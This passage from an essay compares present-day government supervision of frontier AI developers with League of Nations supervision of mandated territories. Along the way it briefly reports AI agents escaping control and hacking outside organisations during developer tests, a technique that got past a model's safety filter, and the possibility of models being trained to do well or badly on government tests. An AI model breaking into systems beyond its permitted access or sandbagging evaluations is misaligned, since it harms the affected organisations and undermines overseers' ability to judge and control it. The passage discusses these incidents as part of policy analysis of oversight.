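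Politico reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). If the report is right, Anthropic refused an expensive request and complied only when ordered to, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would have predicted.

Commerce let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again in late June, and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable returned the next day with a new filter. Anthropic said the filter stopped Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. In a letter seen by Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models,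 and to report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic did not meet these commitments.

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to important models and their safeguards, assign staff to work alongside the testers, and supply computing power for government research. Some of this continued nearly two years of existing work, but the company described other parts as new. In under three weeks, the threat had led Anthropic to offer more cooperation than it had previously offered.

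It is less clear that the controls rested on sound technical judgement. Anthropic said that researchers at the American centre, then called CAISI, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the researchers already thought so on 12 June, Commerce either acted against the view of its own testers or did not ask them.

OpenAI received a request, not an order. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", according to *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk intelligence firm RANE. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

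OpenAI said what it would otherwise have done, so the US government clearly changed the timing of the release. The order to Anthropic two weeks earlier probably made the government's request harder to refuse, though OpenAI might have accepted a 12-day delay anyway to stay on good terms with the government. To show that the delay made GPT-5.6 any safer, OpenAI or the government would have to say what testers found in those 12 days and what the company changed.

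### What remained voluntary

Critics on both the left and the right concluded that the United States was now in effect licensing AI models. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made the argument on the day of OpenAI's limited release. Adam Conner made it at greater length in the left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner still wanted Congress to let the executive restrict a dangerous model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. Anthropic, too, said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

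A developer can still legally decline to take part. An essay in Just Security argued that courts would soon stop any compulsory approval scheme without a basis in statute. Export law may not provide that basis. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog suggested that the export rules were a "strained fit" for access to a model, and noted that in May 2025 the administration had rescinded a rule that would have brought model weights under them.

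But a company whose main product is off the market cannot wait long for a judge to rule. Anthropic complied the same day, and the controls lasted 18 days, which is very little time to settle a new question of law. A threat may therefore work even if its legal basis is weak. An American developer that wants to sell its best models abroad can still choose how much to help the testers, but refusing them access would be a large risk.

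### A secret standard

The White House said it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. It would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued. In September the government released 132 pages, which the AI critic Gary Marcus found almost entirely uninformative (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

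On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 further records it had found, which total 60 pages. The official list of these records includes a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides.

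Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers could train their models to do well or badly on the government's hacking tests if it published them. But that does not justify hiding which companies get early access or what law the government relies on, both of which Protect Democracy had asked about. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal site Lawfare, added that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing them with foreign governments. The last question directly affects the British institute, because most of the leading developers it tests are American.

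The Mandates Commission also did most of its work in private, but the text of each mandate was public. A Syrian petitioner could compare what France did with what it had agreed to do. Only someone who has read the framework can make that comparison for OpenAI or for the officials who approved GPT-5.6. Secrecy also makes the threat less effective at improving safety, because a company can avoid a penalty by behaving well only if it knows what counts as good behaviour. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that most employees of AI developers have no security clearance. The engineers who build the safeguards may therefore not know the standard either.

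### Powers in Europe, California and Britain

The European Commission has a much clearer legal basis. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself and restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can also fine a developer for breaching the safety rules or for giving an incomplete or misleading answer. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the developer can challenge it at the EU's Court of Justice.

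By 6 December the Commission had only asked questions. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the break-ins by their agents, including whether any organisations in the EU were affected. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, a spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that some lawyers doubt the Act applies, because it exempts research and the break-ins happened during tests. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. If it loses that argument, the internal use of models before release may fall largely outside its powers.

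California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating OpenAI in September, served a subpoena on the 30th and sued on 16 November. He accused OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices. Bonta relied on older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances rather than the state's AI safety law, whose reporting threshold the Hugging Face attack had not met. He is seeking binding orders, the surrender of any resulting profits, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

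If a court counted one violation per incident, 80 incidents would cost the two defendants only $400,000 combined. Another method, such as counting the people misled, could produce a far larger sum. But OpenAI would probably care more about a court order on how it must run its tests than about the money.

Britain has been slower to legislate. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but no such law had passed by December 2026. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September, but Business Quarter reported in December that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted agreement on international principles first. A developer that refuses to give the British institute access therefore has less to fear from Parliament than from Commerce or the European Commission. This makes the institute's success in obtaining access better evidence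 for the Chayeses' view than anything in the American record, although developers may also cooperate in the hope of shaping a later law.

### Disclosure under compulsion

California's complaint supports both sides of the argument about candour. The state alleges in it that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests, although the company had told the public about only 27 of these incidents. If these figures are right, a state with the power to demand answers learned of over 50 incidents that months of press coverage and voluntary reports had not revealed. However, the two counts may use different definitions of an incident, and the larger one comes from the state, which is suing OpenAI.

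Bonta also accused OpenAI of stonewalling. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. A company facing a lawsuit will naturally let its lawyers decide what to hand over. OpenAI had been more open with the visiting researchers from METR and Redwood Research, who could not sue and had agreed not to look into several subjects.

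The two kinds of inquiry seem to produce different information. The researchers could read what the agents had written and work out why they attacked, which a lawyer with a subpoena might not have known to ask about. The attorney general obtained a total that OpenAI had strong reasons to withhold. LawAI, a legal research institute, concluded that voluntary reports were not enough. Its director of US policy, Mackenzie Arnold, called for mandatory incident reports and a power to investigate serious incidents.

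Compulsion may also encourage voluntary disclosure elsewhere. OpenAI announced its agreements with four outside assessors on the day that California sued. It must have been negotiating them for some time, but it had also known about the state's investigation since September. A company that expects to defend its safety practices in court gains something from having independent assessors.

American aviation shows that a state can combine compulsory and voluntary reporting. Airlines must report accidents, but pilots can also report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, and the regulator generally does not use those reports against them. It matters that pilots report to NASA rather than to the regulator, because NASA cannot punish them or take away their licences.

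### Threats with other purposes

The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic before the export controls. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after Anthropic refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that officials were more interested in punishing Anthropic than worried about Fable.

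The treatment of OpenAI counts somewhat against this, because the company was on better terms with the administration and its model was held back too. Also, the conditions Lutnick listed were about security, not military contracts. But a government can have two motives at once, and there may be few internal papers that would help tell them apart. According to S&P Global (2026), a senior Commerce official told a House committee in July that no other agency had reviewed the controls and that no such review had been needed.

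The danger exists regardless of what happened in June. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that an administration able to hold up a release could extract concessions unrelated to safety, including limits on what a model may say. A company would have good reason to agree to such demands. Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing, and investors would not welcome the risk of the government switching off its main product again. In response to the shutdown, some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and wanted Europe to depend less on American models.

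A selfish motive does not always make oversight worse. Germany's resentment at losing its colonies made it a useful critic of the mandates, for example over Tanganyika. But Germany could not shut anything down, so it had to persuade other governments, publicly and by citing a published text, that Britain was breaking a rule, whereas Commerce did not have to persuade anyone before sending its letter.

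The threat of compulsion may make it harder for testers to learn about weaknesses. CAISI belonged to the department that issued the order, so a developer that told the centre about a weakness was also telling the officials who could take its model off the market. Anthropic has promised to share such findings quickly. Other developers may repair a weakness first and report it later, or not at all.

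## Were supervised territories governed better than ordinary colonies?

A repealed decree or an abandoned annexation suggests that supervision mattered in that case, but it does not show whether people in the mandates generally lived better than people in ordinary colonies, which had no international supervisor.

### Finding a fair comparison

The best test would compare two similar territories under the same ruler, one supervised and one not. If France taxed people less in the supervised territory, its general colonial policy could not explain the difference. It also helps that territories came under League supervision because Germany and the Ottoman Empire had lost a war, not because their new rulers were unusually willing to accept criticism.

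Few supervised territories can be usefully compared with an ordinary colony. Britain ran its parts of Togoland and the Cameroons largely together with the neighbouring Gold Coast and Nigeria, so they had little separate government to compare. Neither Britain nor France had an ordinary colony much like Iraq or Syria.

The African and Pacific mandates were German colonies until the First World War, and some of their differences from neighbouring colonies began under German rule. Figures in Meier zu Selhausen (2025), in *German Colonialism in Africa and the Pacific, 1884-1914*, imply that Germany's African colonies had about seven times as much railway per square kilometre as France's colonies south of the Sahara, although more than half of the German track was in South West Africa. German Togo needed almost no money from Berlin. A well-funded clinic in French Togoland might therefore owe more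 to German railways and customs revenue than to the Mandates Commission.

Two territories governed by Australia offer one of the better comparisons. Between the wars, Australia ran Papua as a colony and New Guinea, on the same island, as a mandate, with separate administrations, according to the magazine Inside Story. Supervision did not obviously make New Guinea better governed than Papua. In 1929 the Commission said it still had concerns about New Guinea after reading Australia's annual report and hearing from its representative, according to *New Guinea*, a newspaper report on Papers Past. Employers in New Guinea relied heavily on indentured labour, whereas Papua's lieutenant-governor, Hubert Murray, had a reputation for protecting villagers. But New Guinea had inherited large plantations from the Germans, and the Commission never examined Papua, so its records cover only one side of the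 comparison.

### Buell and Bunche on Togo and Dahomey

French Togoland and the neighbouring French colony of Dahomey, now Benin, are probably the best pair in Africa for comparing a supervised territory with an ordinary colony. Two American political scientists studied them between the wars and disagreed about whether Togoland was governed better.

In *The Native Problem in Africa* (1928), Raymond Leslie Buell, who had taught at Harvard, argued that French policy on military service, education and the treatment of Africans was better in the mandates than in the colonies. According to Robinson's *Ralph Bunche and African Studies* (2008), he supported this with figures on taxes, conscription and social services, and with the views of a few members of Togo's elite. Even the most pro-French Africans in Lomé, Togo's capital, said they would not live in the French colony of Dahomey, because their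 relatives there had to do military service.

Buell suggested the subject to Ralph Bunche, a young political scientist at Howard University, and helped him get access to sensitive colonial records. Bunche then designed his Harvard doctoral thesis to test Buell's claim. He consulted records in Paris, London and Geneva and did fieldwork in both territories. In 1934 he concluded that the two differed little and that French economic interests shaped the government of both.

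Bunche collected data on the same subjects as Buell, but he thought the best evidence was whether Africans noticed a difference in their welfare. He wrote that to the Togolese, the French were just more colonial administrators, with "a new and strange language and a knack for collecting taxes".

Bunche wanted to know whether ordinary Togolese had noticed a change when their country went from being a German colony to a French mandate. This approach gave weight to the people whom supervision was supposed to help, but it had two weaknesses. The Togolese had acquired a new ruler and a supervisor at about the same time, so their impressions could not separate the effects of the two. They were also unlikely to notice burdens they had been spared. They had not lived under French conscription, and those without relatives in Dahomey, a neighbouring French colony, may not have known that they had escaped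 it.

*Enforcing Colonial Rule* (Cogneau and Mo, 2024) gives an idea of that burden by examining conscription and the head tax in six colonies of French West Africa, including Dahomey, from 1919 to 1949. The authorities almost always met their recruitment targets, although about three quarters of eligible men were unfit and another fifth stayed away. Conscripts served an estimated 7 million days in 1925, equivalent to about 19,000 men serving at any one time. In the early 1920s France sent some of its West African troops to Syria, using men from unsupervised colonies to control a mandate. The study does not cover Togo, which was not part of French West Africa. Matching figures for Togo would show how much its people gained.

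If France did spare Togo from conscription, the League's rules may not have been the reason. The mandates banned military training of the inhabitants except for police work and local defence, but Logan noted in *The System of International Trusteeship* (1946) that France had an exemption because of its military needs in Europe. French officials may have feared criticism in Geneva or doubted the loyalty of people whom Germany had recently ruled, and their letters might show which. Buell's finding also has little bearing on Tanganyika, because Britain normally filled its African regiments with volunteers, so there was usually no conscription for supervision to prevent.

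Despite his doubts about the mandates, Bunche later directed the UN's trusteeship division, where he worked out how to collect yearly data on political, economic and social conditions in each trust territory.

### What Pedersen and Callahan measure

Among later historians, Susan Pedersen's view is closer to Bunche's and Michael Callahan's is closer to Buell's. Pedersen saw no general difference in how mandates and colonies were governed, though she told the Toynbee Prize Foundation that there was much variation. Callahan wrote a two-volume history of the British and French mandates in Africa. According to the publisher's summary, reproduced by the bookseller Powell's, the mandates system there reduced militarism, made trade more equal, increased the emphasis on Africans' interests and ended the extension of European sovereignty.

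Callahan's history covers five mandates, all in class B, the class for which the League had set the most detailed conditions. Supervision therefore had a relatively good chance of working there. Pedersen covers all fourteen mandates, including Syria, South West Africa and Western Samoa, where the ruling powers used some of the worst violence of the period.

Callahan and Pedersen also use different evidence. Callahan examines national politics, pressure groups and the colonial bureaucracies of Britain and France, according to a summary of his first volume at the online shop Mighty Ape. Such sources are useful for learning how officials changed their policies and what reasons they gave. Pedersen chose disputes that attracted attention in Geneva and studied them in the territories, the ruling countries and the League. This selection probably makes the mandates look worse than a random sample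 of districts would, because a well-run district seldom caused a dispute. She decided against a systematic comparison because the territories differed in too many ways, so her conclusion is a judgement based on very wide reading rather than a test like Bunche's.

Some of the effects Callahan describes are compatible with Pedersen's view. Equal trade mainly helped foreign merchants, and a farmer gained nothing immediate from a ruling that France was not sovereign over his land. Pedersen thinks the system's main effect was on international norms. But the two historians seem to disagree about whether the mandatory powers gave more weight to Africans' interests.

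The evidence from everyday government mostly supports Pedersen on that point. France kept the *indigénat* in its mandates as well as its colonies. Under this separate legal regime, officials could punish African subjects without a normal trial. According to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, the mandatory powers broadly followed their own colonial doctrines in the mandates.

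Logan, a historian at Howard University, found from the powers' own annual reports that spending on education and health in the African mandates stayed "ridiculously small" until the eve of the Second World War. He also saw no appreciable progress towards self-government there between 1919 and 1939. Supervision did not produce good schools or clinics. But Logan's article does not compare this spending with spending in neighbouring colonies, which may have been even lower.

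### Borders and dates of independence

Economists have used the division of Germany's colonies after the First World War as a natural experiment. Meier zu Selhausen singles out studies by Cogneau and Moradi in 2014 and by Dupraz in 2019, which examine the long-term effects of British and French rule on education and work. Britain and France both answered to the League, and later to the UN, for their parts of Togo and Cameroon. A gap in schooling across the border might show that the choice of ruler mattered, but any effect that supervision had on both sides would cancel out.

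The border between French Togoland and Dahomey would suit the question better, since France ruled both sides. Another possible comparison is within former German Cameroon. France had ceded part of that territory, known as New Cameroon, to Germany in 1911, and after the First World War returned it to French Equatorial Africa as ordinary colonial territory. The rest of the French Cameroons became a mandate. Both areas had passed from German to French rule, but the League supervised only the mandate.

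They were far from identical, however. Germany had held New Cameroon for only a few years, and French military operations continued there in the 1920s and 1930s, according to 1914-1918-online. Local conditions can easily distort such a comparison, and a researcher who ignored them might credit the League with the effect of a good port. *Metropolitan Blueprints of Colonial Taxation* (2014), a study of British and French Africa, stressed how far colonial governments adapted their taxes to local circumstances.

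Dates of independence are easier to compare. The table pairs supervised territories with neighbouring colonies under the same ruler.

| Ruler | Supervised territory | Neighbouring colony | First to become independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Togo, April 1960 | Dahomey, August 1960 | Supervised, by three months |
| France | Cameroon, January 1960 | Gabon, August 1960 | Supervised, by seven months |
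| Britain | Tanganyika, December 1961 | Uganda, October 1962; Kenya, December 1963 | Supervised, by ten months and two years |
| Britain | British Togoland, March 1957, as part of Ghana | Gold Coast, March 1957 | Neither |
| Britain | British Cameroons, June and October 1961, divided between Nigeria and Cameroon | Nigeria, October 1960 | Unsupervised, by eight to twelve months |
| Belgium | Rwanda and Burundi, July 1962 | Congo, June 1960 | Unsupervised, by two years |
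| Australia | New Guinea, September 1975 | Papua, September 1975 | Neither |

Supervised territories did not consistently become independent earlier than ordinary colonies, and most of the gaps are under a year. Much of Kenya's longer delay was due to its white settlers. These dates are evidence about UN trusteeship more than the League's system, since none of these territories was close to independence in 1939.

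The gaps could also be small because supervision affected the neighbouring colonies too. France gave Togo its own ministers in 1956 and introduced ministers in its West African colonies the next year. If UN pressure contributed to the change in Togo, France would have found it hard to refuse Dahomey something similar. The two territories would then have become independent at nearly the same time because supervision had influenced both.

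### Designing the same test for AI

An equivalent study would compare AI models that a safety institute had tested with models it had not. Because developers choose whether to take part, the study would face a selection problem that hardly affects the colonial comparison. Suppose that, without testing, careful developers' models have ten serious flaws and careless developers' models have 30, and that testing removes two. If only the careful developers take part, tested models will have eight flaws and untested models 30. A simple comparison would wrongly attribute the whole difference of 22 flaws to testing.

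The bias can also work in the opposite direction. If developers give institutes their most capable models, which can do the most harm, the tested models may look more dangerous than the untested ones even if testing has made them safer. The company scorecards cannot resolve this, because they give each company a single grade and do not separate tested models from untested ones.

A researcher could instead compare models from one developer, much as Bunche compared two territories under France. That would remove differences between companies, but improvements can spread from one model to another. If Britain's AI Security Institute finds a weakness in a filter that protects several models, the developer will probably fix it for all of them. The untested models would improve too, so the comparison would understate what the institute achieved.

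Developers could deal with the problem of choice by agreeing in advance to let an institute pick at random which of their models received a longer test before release. Outside testers who did not know which models had received it would then spend the same number of hours looking for serious flaws in each. Researchers would also record whether the developer had delayed a release or added a safeguard. But leading developers release few major models, and with ten in each group, chance could hide all but a large effect.

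An experiment on individual flaws would give results sooner. Suppose testers found 60 minor flaws in an unreleased model. They could report a random half immediately, wait two weeks, check which of the 60 the developer had repaired, and then report the other half. If the developer had repaired 24 of the 30 reported flaws and six of the 30 unreported ones, the reports would account for about 18 repairs. The developer's own staff would probably have made the other six repairs to reported flaws anyway.

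An institute could not responsibly delay a warning about a flaw that might help someone build a weapon, so this experiment would have to leave out the most important findings. It would also measure only repairs, which developers usually want to make. Researchers would still need to compare whole models to learn whether testing can lead a company to postpone a profitable release.

Even a rough comparison requires a list of which models an institute tested, which versions, and when. NIST did not name the models in the American centre's evaluations, and system cards provide only some of the missing information. For example, a researcher relying on Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro could easily have concluded that outsiders tested the model before its release, although the British institute received it only afterwards.
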